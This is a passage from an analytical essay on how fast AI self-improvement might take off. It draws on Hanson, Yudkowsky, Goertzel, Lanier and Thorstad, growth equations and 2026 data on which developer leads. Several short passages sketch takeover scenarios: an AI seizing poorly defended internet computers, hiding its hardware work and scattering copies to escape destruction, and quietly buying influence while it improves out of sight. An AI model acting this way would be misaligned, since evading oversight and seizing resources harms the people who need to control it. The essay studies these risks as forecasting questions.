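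In Hanson's example, if the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, the growth rate that year is only 6% higher than before, so 4% growth would become a little over 4.2%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. Hanson (2000) admitted to the Extropians list, under the subject line *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, that he was basically predicting a singularity.

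Hanson's position is gradual only in a limited sense. The new mode would take some years to become dominant, and *Testing My Growth Model*, a later restatement, allows five. After that, output would double every 2.3 weeks and grow a thousandfold in under six months. Output doesn't directly measure the ability of the best AI, but it is hard to see how an economy could grow that fast while its machines stayed near the human level. Once the change is complete, growth in Hanson's scenario is as fast as in a hard takeoff. His scenario differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in the several years of visible acceleration that come first and in how many people take part.

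The forecast rests on only three ratios, one of which concerns brain size instead of output, and all the early figures depend on rough guesses about ancient populations. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *does economic history point toward a singularity* noted that Hanson's paper, like nearly all of this literature, has no systematic way of measuring how well a curve fits such noisy data. Hanson did check his method by using only the figures up to 1900. This gave a doubling time of 6.4 years for industry, almost the same as with the full data, but moved the date when industry takes over from 2020 to 2060. Actual growth also suggests a date later than 2020. When two modes contribute equally, the formula makes growth the average of their two rates, which would have been about 5.5% a year in 2020, but world output grew by roughly 3 to 4% a year in the 2010s. Hanson (2000),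 a revision finished that December, says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century.

Yudkowsky objected to the method as well as the data. He thought that comparison with past cases works well when the same causes are still at work, as when people estimate how long an ordinary project will take. But he argued that when the causes change, the trend may stop, and people can at best think through the new causes and draw loose conclusions. He pointed out that house prices rose for years and then fell, even though the way housing markets work had not changed. When he asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

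Given that answer, the growth modes are only weak evidence against a hard takeoff. If the pattern has up to an even chance of failing, a much faster change and no change at all both remain plausible. The pattern still makes it reasonable to ask those who expect a hard takeoff for an equally detailed argument.

### What cheap machine workers would do to growth

Past growth modes don't indicate what would start the next one. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested that machine intelligence at the human level or above could. Ten years earlier, he had worked out how this might happen. He announced the first results to the Extropians list on 30 September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and set out the model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

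In its simplest form, output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers, and all other capital, such as factories and roads. Ordinary computers help human workers. Machine intelligence replaces them, and owners can make as much of it as they find profitable. The steady growth rate of the economy is then

growth = (t + hα + cγ) / (1 − β − γ)

where t is the growth of general technology, h the growth of the human population and c the rate at which computers get cheaper. The Greek letters measure how much output depends on human labour (α), other capital (β) and computers (γ). Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: 1% for t, 1.5% for h, computer prices that halve every two years (a c of about 35%), and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 for α, β and γ.

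Before machine intelligence, the top line is about 2.1% and the bottom line is 0.48. Dividing the first by the second gives growth of 4.3% a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. When machines can do all human work, the 0.25 for human labour shifts to computers. The top line rises to about 10.4% because most of the work now gets cheaper as fast as computers do. The bottom line falls to 0.23 because workers have become something the economy can produce and reinvest in. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

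The result changes considerably with the assumptions. If output depends about a fifth more on each of these inputs, the doubling time falls below six months. If customers insist on humans for some jobs, so that α falls only to 0.05, not to zero, the doubling time is 27 months. Hanson also showed that a more realistic version, in which computers take over one type of job after another, avoids the sudden switch.

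None of this is a hard takeoff, but that result depends mostly on the assumption that technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects. This rules out an AI that speeds up AI research. Hanson said he made this choice so that nobody could blame his dramatic results on a peculiar model. He also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. When α falls only from 0.25 to 0.241 in that version, with computers taking up the difference, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. When α falls to 0.24, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without end. With this feedback, the model that best supports gradual growth becomes something like Yudkowsky's, and whether growth stays gradual depends on the unknown returns on improvement, which Yudkowsky later called "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

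Yudkowsky did not make this point when the paper came out. He put his own objections aside and recommended an essay by Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, which he thought Hanson would find more convincing because it started from similar assumptions.

The paper also shows that growth spread across many firms may do little for workers. Wages rise with computer power while machines do few jobs, but once machines can do nearly everything, wages fall as fast as computer prices. People's incomes then keep up only if they own a share of the machines and other capital. When Hanson argued that gains would be widely shared, he meant that no single project would take them all.

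### Companies, and a team that improved its own tools

A week into the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan, another member of the Extropians list, suggested that superhuman intelligence had already arrived. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but companies produce both. Sullivan described the market as an ocean of minds that exchange ideas through language, writing and prices, and that form large structures when there is a use for them. One such structure sent people to the Moon and then dissolved, and its parts went on to other work. Firms also modify themselves by hiring, reorganising, merging and buying better equipment, sometimes to get better at modifying themselves.

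Sullivan concluded that linking minds directly to each other might transform everyone's life while an outside economist saw only a modest rise in output. A few days later he made a similar point about computers. Engineers use one generation of chips to design the next, so better machines had been helping to make better machines for years. He could see why this would produce exponential growth, but not why that growth would become explosive.

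Comparing AI with a company is a useful corrective to Good's argument, which compares the machine with one person. If the right comparison is with Boeing, an AI somewhat cleverer than any individual would still be far from matching it. Yudkowsky's answer can be pieced together from his other writing. A company rearranges people but cannot redesign them, and he thought that adding more minds of the same kind was worth much less than having a better kind. A company also cannot copy its best engineer a thousand times overnight. These differences suggest that an AI organisation could improve faster than any company has, but it might still be slowed, as companies are, by waiting for suppliers, customers and test results.

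In November 2008 Hanson looked for a case that was closer to a seed AI. He imagined a firm called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The firm keeps its best tools to itself, keeps improving them in private, and starts competing openly only when it can undercut nearly every industry in the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

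Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying rapid improvement in private. Engelbart argued in 1962 that computers could become a set of tools for improving tools, and he led a team that built them. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse most of them had seen, along with text editing on a screen, video conferencing and linked documents. His team used what it built. Hanson thought that if the approach could work at all, it should have worked here, with the most powerful invention of the century and a leader who understood it years before others did. Instead Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Their tools don't seem to have made them radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much. He thought most tools need thousands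 of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these build up slowly among a large community of makers and users.

According to a summary of his reply, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky accepted that the mouse made people more productive, but argued that the process never took off because the mouse didn't make them much better at finding the next gain in productivity. A mouse helps a programmer edit code but does little for the hard part, which is knowing what to write. In this account, the mouse is like a reactor with too few layers of uranium. A commenter on *recursion magic*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, argued that writing, science and computers had all widened the range of things people could improve, including their own methods, and asked why the word "recursive" should be reserved for changes to the design of a mind.

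Both sides can explain Engelbart's failure, so it doesn't decide much between them. It does show that a feedback loop that looks fast on paper may be slow in practice, and that someone in 1968 would have struggled to tell which it was. Yudkowsky's test was that an invention should be comparable in importance to animal brains or human brains, since farming "sets too low a standard", but this is hard to apply in advance. It is more informative that Engelbart's mouse, linked documents and networked computers changed the world, but only after other people had developed them over decades, and that most of the benefit went to others.

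### Would one project pull away?

Hanson approached this question of locality by asking how much better the best product is than its rivals when several firms compete to make an ordinary product, such as the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The gap tends to be large if firms start with unequal resources, if winning once makes it easier to win again, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to arrive can seize something valuable and easily defend it. The gap tends to be small if firms learn what their rivals are doing, share standards that make copying easy, or buy from one another, so that a winner's gains also go to its suppliers.

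Hanson argued that major transitions in history have become less winner-take-all. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. Farming and industry also displaced what came before them, but Hanson thought success was spread far more evenly among the people who adopted them, mainly because information leaked more easily. He expected success with AI to be spread widely too, as it was with farming and industry.

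Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but disagreed about which would matter most. He gave the most weight to the advantage that builds on itself, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also added three factors. AI projects may build such different systems that one cannot easily use another's parts. Researchers with similar aims share their work, as Engelbart did, but projects racing for a single prize, or whose members want different futures, have reason not to. Control of a computer, unlike a good design, cannot be shared, so an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended machines could then defend them against rivals.

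Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. The disagreement more or less stopped there. Settling it would require comparing how fast a leader's advantage grows with how fast the leader's discoveries spread, and neither man had figures for an AI project.

Hanson later described what he thought the local scenario requires, in a passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016). A small team with tiny resources finds a powerful new AI design that everyone else has missed, and keeps it secret long enough to find several related designs. Within days to months, its system is better at innovating, or at stealing, than the rest of the world put together, including all the other AIs. Hanson compared this to the plot of a comic book. He gave fifteen arguments against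 it, including that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, and that most progress does not come from a few geniuses.

Several of the fifteen bear on Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees. Hanson argued that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that people won by sharing culture. Knowledge builds up once a species can pass on more than it forgets, so a small difference in brains may be enough to cross that threshold. If this is right, the human case shows sudden success for a population that shared what it knew, and is little evidence about a single mind working alone. But the population that crossed the threshold left its relatives far behind. A reader complained that Hanson states his points more strongly than his sources support, and Muehlhauser agreed.

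### Leads and lags in 2026

Hanson thought that brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, would probably arrive before hand-written AI programs, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. Neither came first, and the leading systems of 2026 are large trained models. We can now look at how long one developer stays ahead of the others.

So far the evidence favours Hanson. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into a single capability index, counted 17 changes at the top of the index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks. Training alone can take that long, so a rival that overtakes in seven weeks was probably already close behind, working on similar ideas with similar equipment, rather than starting again by copying the leader. Hanson expected leaks and shared standards to produce this pattern.

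In 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models of any kind. For how widely the gains spread, this gap matters more than which company leads, because the lead could change hands among a few very rich companies without anyone else benefiting. With open weights, a firm that cannot afford to train such a model can get one nearly as good within half a year, though it must still pay for the computers to run it.

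However, developers have withheld some of their strongest models or released them only in part. An index can compare only the models its compilers can test, so it doesn't count the lead a company has when it uses a better model internally for several months before anyone outside sees it. Rivals also learn less from a model they cannot use. Yudkowsky worried about a project that kept its best system to itself and used it to develop the next one. Withholding models makes that possible, whatever the reason for it, but doesn't show that any project is pulling ahead this way, since several companies could be holding back models of about the same strength.

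Unlike the small team in Hanson's comic book, these companies also have enormous computing power and already sell to much of the world. One of them could pull far ahead without a secret breakthrough, by being the first to apply a slightly better model and a great many chips to AI research. Hanson's strongest arguments, about the rarity of big insights, don't apply here. His arguments about leaks and trade still do, though leaks and trade would have to restrain a much larger leader.

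The larger difficulty is that all these figures come from a period when people still direct the research. The faster ability grows, the further behind a four-month lag leaves a follower. If ability doubles every year, a follower four months behind has about four-fifths of the leader's ability. If it doubles every month, the follower has a sixteenth. If it doubles every fortnight, about the rate Hanson's growth modes suggest for the next economy, the follower has less than a four-hundredth. A two-month takeoff would be over before open-weight models reached the level at which it began, and a takeoff of a few days would fit easily within a single seven-week stay at the top.

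If growth is as fast as Hanson forecasts, his forecast that it will be widely shared depends more heavily on ideas spreading faster than they do now. That could happen, because followers would have capable AIs too and could use them to work out what the leader had done. A leader that needs chips and electricity from other firms would also share some of its gains by paying the prices they ask. But if ideas continue to spread mainly because people change jobs, read papers and talk to each other, followers will stay some months behind while the leader speeds up. The most useful early sign would be a growing gap between the best model inside a company and the best one available outside it, but people outside the company can't measure that gap from released models alone.

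## The case that self-improvement would stall or depend on people for years

Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but they disagreed about how suddenly. Some other writers thought self-improvement would run into limits and stop, so that no takeoff would come at any speed. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did expect a takeoff, but only after a long period in which people taught and repaired the system. These two views are easy to confuse because both predict an AI that at first improves slowly and needs people at every step, but only Goertzel expected that period to end.

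### Software that lags behind hardware

In 1998 Vinge thought the second most likely outcome was that no singularity would happen, because software might be too complex for programmers to manage, but he did not develop the point. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, did so in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), which attacked a group of beliefs that culminated in the prediction that computers would overtake people in about 2020. He wrote that if computers are going to design their own successors, someone has to write the software that starts the process, and people had shown no sign of being able to. He thought believers were confusing ideal computers with real ones.

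Hardware was then doubling in speed about every year and a half, but Lanier saw software becoming slower and more bloated as machines improved. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. Although his new laptop was far faster, it had to run overnight to do the same job.

Part of Lanier's explanation is mathematical. At the rate he gave, computers become about a hundred times faster in ten years. If the number of files also rises a hundredfold, indexing still takes an hour when the work grows in proportion to the number of files, but a hundred hours when it grows with the square of that number. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so data had to wait to be transferred. Lanier also called software "brittle" because it breaks before it bends, and the larger a program gets, the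 more old code its programmers have to work around.

Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because of the nature of software. An AI programmer might avoid people's mistakes, but it would still face any difficulty inherent in software. He thought the nature of software was the more likely cause, though he claimed only "metaphorical support" for this view. In every system he knew of, the parts that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He therefore doubted that a neural network running on an ordinary computer would grow large enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system.

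The comparison with germs no longer holds up well. Similar short programs can produce one neural network that translates and another that plays Go, because training changes their weights so much. Lanier had named speech recognition and translation as exceptions to his complaint, and trained networks later became the standard method for both. Engineers avoided part of the software problem by training systems instead of writing most of the software by hand. His point about mismatched parts still applies, because a trained system is also limited by its slowest component.

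Readers on the Extropians list did not dispute that software had failed to keep up with hardware. Molloy (2000) asked who would disagree, but complained that Lanier had written mostly about computers and software, looked only briefly at biotechnology and nanotechnology, and paid too little attention to robotics. Lanier wrote that hardware growth would not overcome these problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. His argument is mainly against expecting a takeoff from faster chips, and it leaves room for one if someone makes those achievements. If nobody did, he described "a planet of helpdesks", where maintaining computers would occupy almost everyone alive after another twenty or thirty years of better hardware and mediocre software.

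### Heat, power and the speed of light

In May 2002 Robert Bradbury, a member of the Extropians list, argued that the hardware an AI needs makes a sharp takeoff unlikely, even if its software is good. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the parts of a very fast mind have to be close together. Such a concentrated machine uses a lot of power, gives off a lot of heat and is vulnerable to radiation. Bradbury concluded that nobody could build one without attracting attention, since some of the systems needed to detect it already existed.

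Corbin (2002) replied that an office building could hold a lot of computing power even with the technology of the time, and that a few floors might be used to redesign the hardware in secret. The AI might become clever quickly enough to scatter small pieces of itself out of range before anyone dropped a hydrogen bomb on it. He also noted that Bradbury's source on detection, a paper by Robert Freitas, was about runaway nanotechnology and did not mention AI.

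A rough calculation supports Corbin on signal delay. Light crosses a building 100 metres long in a third of a millionth of a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and need more than a thousandth of a second to cross a brain. A machine as big as an office block could therefore pass signals from end to end thousands of times faster than a brain can. A machine spread around the world could not, because light takes about 67 thousandths of a second to reach the far side. So Bradbury was right that the speed of light favours putting the machine in one place, but that limit would not keep such a machine near human speed. Heat and power use might reveal the machine, but that would affect a takeoff only if someone noticed in time and acted.

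Bradbury had also suggested that people might have a thousand years or so to adapt, which made him doubt a hard takeoff "at least in the physical realm". Eugen Leitl, another list member, accepted that machinery can spread through the solar system only so fast, and that some technologies might have to wait until their builders controlled a star's entire output. But he pointed out that exponential growth soon becomes very large. He thought it would not take many years to dim the Sun if the builders used small asteroids first and the Moon soon after.

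These limits apply to physical growth, and neither man proposed a similar limit on thought. An AI could far surpass human ability inside one building years before its factories were finished. Such limits would delay much of what an AI could do to the world, but they would delay the takeoff itself only if the AI needed new hardware or slow experiments to improve.

### Goertzel's long period of teaching

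Goertzel thought that an AI would also need people because they had a great deal to teach it. In April 2001, another member of the Extropians list proposed that a seed AI start in the simple world of its own computer, with disk space as its environment and the user as its god. Goertzel answered that the AI's own system was not a rich enough place to learn in, though the internet might be.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about this on the SL4 mailing list in June 2002. Goertzel expected people to pass on patterns of thought by solving problems together with the AI. He gave the example of mathematical proof, where textbooks rarely explain which strategy to try in which situation, and students learn this by reading proofs and asking questions about them. Programmers learn in much the same way, from other people's code and experienced colleagues. He thought an AI would understand human knowledge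 well before it could drastically rewrite itself, because learning to make purposeful changes to its own code would be harder than learning human language.

Yudkowsky found this extremely odd. He wrote that an AI is right next to source code, while human language is "in another galaxy by comparison", and that it can experiment on code quickly without knowing anything about the outside world. Goertzel replied that most people can talk but can't program. He gave the example of a sentence in which each man owns a dog and all the girls have their own name for it. Structures that tangled are rare in English, he argued, but programmers use them all the time.

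The order in which an AI learns language and code affects the speed of the takeoff. If language comes first, the AI may spend years near the human level, useful and able to talk but unable to redesign itself. If code comes first, it could begin to rewrite itself before it understood people well. Modern language models learned both from text that people had written, which supports Goertzel's view that human examples would supply the skill. The length of the delay is still uncertain, because a system can write good programs without knowing how to design a better AI. Goertzel had drawn a related distinction that February between deeper kinds of self-modification and the kind brains do, in which the basic learning mechanisms stay fixed. Teaching can produce the kind brains do without producing the deeper kinds.

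Goertzel's early estimates of how long the teaching would take were short. In the 2001 post, he said that 15 to 30 people could turn the software of his failed company Webmind into "a real AI" in one to three years. In a later talk, he described raising an AI through the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development, a process he considered hard but well charted. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he gave a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said three years later that seven years were left. The ten-year forecast carried the condition "if we really tried". The deadlines passed without such a system, but conditions like these make it hard to say whether the forecasts were wrong or the conditions were never met. In *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* (2011), Goertzel gave a much later range, about 2040 to 2060, based on extending curves of technological progress.

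Goertzel was more consistent about what would have to come before a hard takeoff. In a 2002 essay, he called the scenario plausible and noted that believers' guesses about its speed ranged from minutes to years. By 2010, according to a quotation in Reducing Suffering, he thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He could not put odds on what would happen after that.

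In *Semihard Takeoff*, Goertzel (2014) rejected a five-minute rise and expected AI to take a few years to go from slightly below human level to far above it, with people and institutions involved throughout. In one of his examples, an AI takes five years to get from a toddler's level to an adult's, and five more to become superhuman. Both scenarios are soft takeoffs by the definitions used here. He later told IFLScience that radically superhuman AI could follow human-level AI within a few years.

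Goertzel doubted a five-minute takeoff partly because he thought someone would notice an AI ordering hardware or using the network strangely. A reader objected that researchers leave programs running for months and go home to sleep, and that people who want a takeoff would not shut the AI down. Goertzel also thought an AI near human level would consider a sudden grab for power too risky. It could instead make money on the financial markets, buy influence in a small country, and pay people there to work for it while it improved. Governments and companies would want to use it anyway, because it would be profitable.

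Both reasons concern how an AI might gain power, not how quickly it could become more intelligent. An AI that avoided attention could still make rapid progress in private, so "a few years" remains a guess. Goertzel also doesn't suggest that people could use this period to stop the process. In his scenario they keep helping because they profit, and he thought only a worldwide dictatorship opposed to AI, or a war that destroyed modern society, could prevent it.

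### Thorstad's reasons to doubt fast growth

Goertzel's doubts were about the beginning of a takeoff, while the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that fast growth could last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which he says is often too slow for what people mean by an intelligence explosion. That growth would still be a soft takeoff, so a soft takeoff would remain possible even if the hypothesis were completely refuted.

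Thorstad first argues that growth accelerating through many orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence, not just a demonstration that it is physically possible. Fast growth often fades. He gives the example of a 1960 model that extrapolated the rise in world population and reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is about eight billion. The example is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it is weaker against someone who expects a new cause to produce the growth. Thorstad's argument is a reason to assign the hypothesis a low probability, but it doesn't identify anything that would stop an AI from improving itself.

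The other four arguments do identify obstacles. Good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. New drugs approved per billion dollars of research, for example, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. An AI might be a better researcher, but Thorstad argues that ideas would still get harder to find, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from the researcher. This is right, but progress also depends on how much effort goes in. The chip industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades by spending far more on research, and an AI that could be copied would add a great deal of research effort. Harder ideas slow a takeoff, but they prevent one only if research effort can't grow fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

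An earlier report from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, used a growth model in which ideas get harder to find. Its median forecast was still only three years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. The forecast shows that progress can be rapid despite diminishing returns. It doesn't show how fast AI would improve after takeoff begins, because most of the progress it covers comes before takeoff as defined here.

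Bottlenecks are a separate obstacle. Thorstad's examples include mining materials, building factories and supplying energy. If an AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth stays as it was, the whole process gets only ten times faster, so twenty years of research would take two. To fit that research into a month, the AI would have to speed up all but about 0.4% of the work. This is strong evidence against a takeoff of days, unless progress can come from software alone. But the arithmetic shows only a limit on speed, whereas Thorstad writes in his summary that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion.

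Of these obstacles, only physical constraints must eventually end growth. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are about ten atoms across, that packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and that chip factories cost billions. But these constraints would rule out a takeoff only if they stopped growth close to human level, and he doesn't show that they would. Other designs might also get more intelligence from the same chips.

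Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. A list member had argued similarly to Yudkowsky in 1998 that ten times the computing power would bring only a modest gain, because hard search problems grow exponentially. Yudkowsky answered that quantum computers might in theory cope with such searches. This was too hopeful, because the best general quantum method known for a blind search only reduces the number of steps to its square root. Thorstad supports his argument with a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more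 intelligent.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends heavily on the choice of units. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against an unchanged opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad reasonably asks believers to propose a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, but neither side can settle the matter by picking a convenient scale. If he is right, a takeoff that relied on more hardware would be slow, and it might stall once hardware stopped improving.

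### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then looks for an argument that could overcome these obstacles. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, helped create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also infers design ability from intelligence, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

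Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more detailed. He divides the effort going into improving an AI, weighted by its quality, by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of improvement requires:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low because people could quickly simplify the first computer model of a brain, give an AI much more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of these would help but sees no reason to think the gains would continue as far as superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. This is less convincing, since nobody has read more than a small fraction of the library, and a system that had read all of it might make connections that no human reader could. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might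 be enough, or that an AI might cross a threshold in general reasoning and start improving itself. Thorstad replies that Bostrom is restating the hope here without adding evidence.

Thorstad's most important objection is to Bostrom's use of history. Bostrom supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with past progress in chips and software. If so, improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad answers that chip capacity is not intelligence, and that effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

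In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. The model assumes that people and the AI contribute equally at first, people's effort stays constant, the AI's effort grows with its intelligence, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. The table keeps the same starting pace and changes only the recalcitrance, to show how much the result depends on it.

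| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling takes | A thousandfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|
| Halves, as Bostrom supposes | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Doubles | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

The middle row is a soft takeoff, and the bottom row is hardly a takeoff at all. Thorstad gives good reasons to reject the top row as a description of the past, but we can't tell from the history of chips which of the other rows applies to AI research. We might not be able to tell from early progress either, since the first doubling takes less than a year and a half in every row. To choose between them, we would need to know how much harder AI research gets as AI improves.

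## Whether each improvement pays for the next

The simplest forecast of a runaway assumes that AI research doesn't get harder at all. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, asked what happens once AIs do the research, if computing speeds double every two years. The blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* reproduces his opening lines, which restate the doubling time as two years of work, then as two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. If the researchers run on the chips they design, each doubling halves the calendar time that two subjective years take. The doublings in his reposted letter therefore take two years, one year, six months and so on. These times add up to four years, so on paper computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

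The series depends on several unstated assumptions. Each doubling has to take the same amount of thought, however advanced the chips already are. The AIs' thinking has to speed up as much as the hardware does. Someone has to build the new chips and move the AIs onto them immediately, and research has to consist only of thought.

Dropping only the last two assumptions makes the forecast takeoff much slower. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, one spent on thinking and one on building a factory, and faster minds shorten only the thinking. The doublings then take 24, 18, 15, 13½ months and so on, but never less than 12. Ten of them take about twelve years instead of four.

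In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later repeated the series with a first doubling of 18 months, which gives a total of 36 months, but wrote that we might not believe it as a quantitative estimate. He still expected researchers who could speed up their own minds to make faster progress than the old trend. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph continued the usual trend past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. For the trend to stay at its usual pace, chips would have to get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got better, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that.

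Giving human engineers better computers makes much less difference. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel's engineers might take 17 months per doubling instead of 18, because, as far as he knew, computing power was not the bottleneck in their work.

### A model with two numbers

We can replace these assumptions with two numbers. The first, a, measures how much research gains from better AI, and the second, b, measures how much harder the next gain is. Bostrom's ratio, which divides the effort going into improvement by its difficulty, then gives the pace in three steps:

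1. When AI ability doubles, the available research effort grows by a factor of 2ᵃ. If a is 1, twice the ability does twice the research. If a is 0, better AI doesn't help with research.
2. The effort needed for another doubling grows by a factor of 2ᵇ. If b is 0, every doubling takes the same effort.
3. So the next doubling takes 2ᵇ/2ᵃ times as long as the last one.

Written as an equation, with A for ability and c for a constant that sets the starting pace, this is

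growth of A per year = c × A^(1 + a − b)

The exponent includes a 1 because growth at a steady percentage already adds more each year as A gets bigger. If a is larger than b, the percentage rises and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if b is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last.

In the series that ends after four years, a = 1 and b = 0. Bostrom's fastest case has the same values. He assumed that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, but he measured difficulty per unit of intelligence. Each doubling contains twice as many units as the one before, so if each unit takes half as much work, the doubling takes the same total work.

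The table shows how long ten doublings take, roughly a thousandfold gain, with a first doubling of either a year or a month.

| Each doubling takes | a − b | Ten doublings, first takes 12 months | Ten doublings, first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 0.32 | 54 months | 4.5 months |
| As long as the last | 0 | 120 months | 10 months |
| 1.25 times as long as the last | −0.32 | 399 months | 33 months |

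Progress that starts with a one-year doubling and accelerates as in the top row would go to infinity after 60 months if nothing stopped it. This is still a soft takeoff by the definition used here. The first five doublings would take more than three years, and the next five only 13 months. So an accelerating takeoff need not be sudden, but its end may leave much less time to respond than its beginning.

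A takeoff can also be fast without accelerating. In the bottom row, where the first doubling takes a month, progress slows from the start, but ability still rises 32-fold in about eight months. To rule out a hard takeoff, people who expect diminishing returns also need a reason to think the first doubling would be slow.

### What the returns have been

In 2013 Yudkowsky had no figures for a and b, but he described three scenarios with different returns. In an "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more thought brings only steady gains, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one. In "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson, AI adds to economic growth, which remains roughly exponential. In an "intelligence explosion", the AI reinvests its gains so quickly that it outpaces human growth. He compared these scenarios to an atomic pile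 below, just above and far above its critical threshold, respectively.

The historical evidence Yudkowsky collected was mixed. Chess ratings rose steadily while hardware improved exponentially, a pattern that Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, traced over more than thirty years. This seems to support the view that self-improvement would fizzle out. But Yudkowsky also compared Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3. By his figures, Rybka was rated 500 points higher with about a fifth of the computing power, so better ideas had more than made up for the weaker hardware. He concluded that no single law covers all returns on thought, and called for models of what causes progress in each case.

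Economists have the most evidence about b. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reports that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found research effort rising while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. This shows that b is above zero, but not whether it is above a. In most of those industries, the product did little of the research, so a was close to zero and only more human effort could keep progress going. If AI did the research, a could be much larger.

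Chip research seems to have had large returns, despite an eighteenfold rise in the research needed for each doubling of capacity. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for the graphics chips that AI uses. These estimates may be too high, because factories also improved through practice and scale. They imply that b is about 0.2 or less, so an AI chip designer whose research sped up in proportion to the power of its own chips would accelerate considerably, if it never had to wait for a factory.

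In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson apply the same method to AI software. They consider what would happen if AI could do all the research but the stock of computers stayed fixed. They count software as having doubled when the same computers can do twice as much AI research, which makes a equal to 1 by definition. They measure r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. In the two-number model, b is 1/r, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

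Their evidence comes mostly from Epoch AI, which estimated r for five kinds of software. The last two columns of the table below are calculations of what each value would mean if it held for AI research as a whole.

| Software | r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings, first takes a year |
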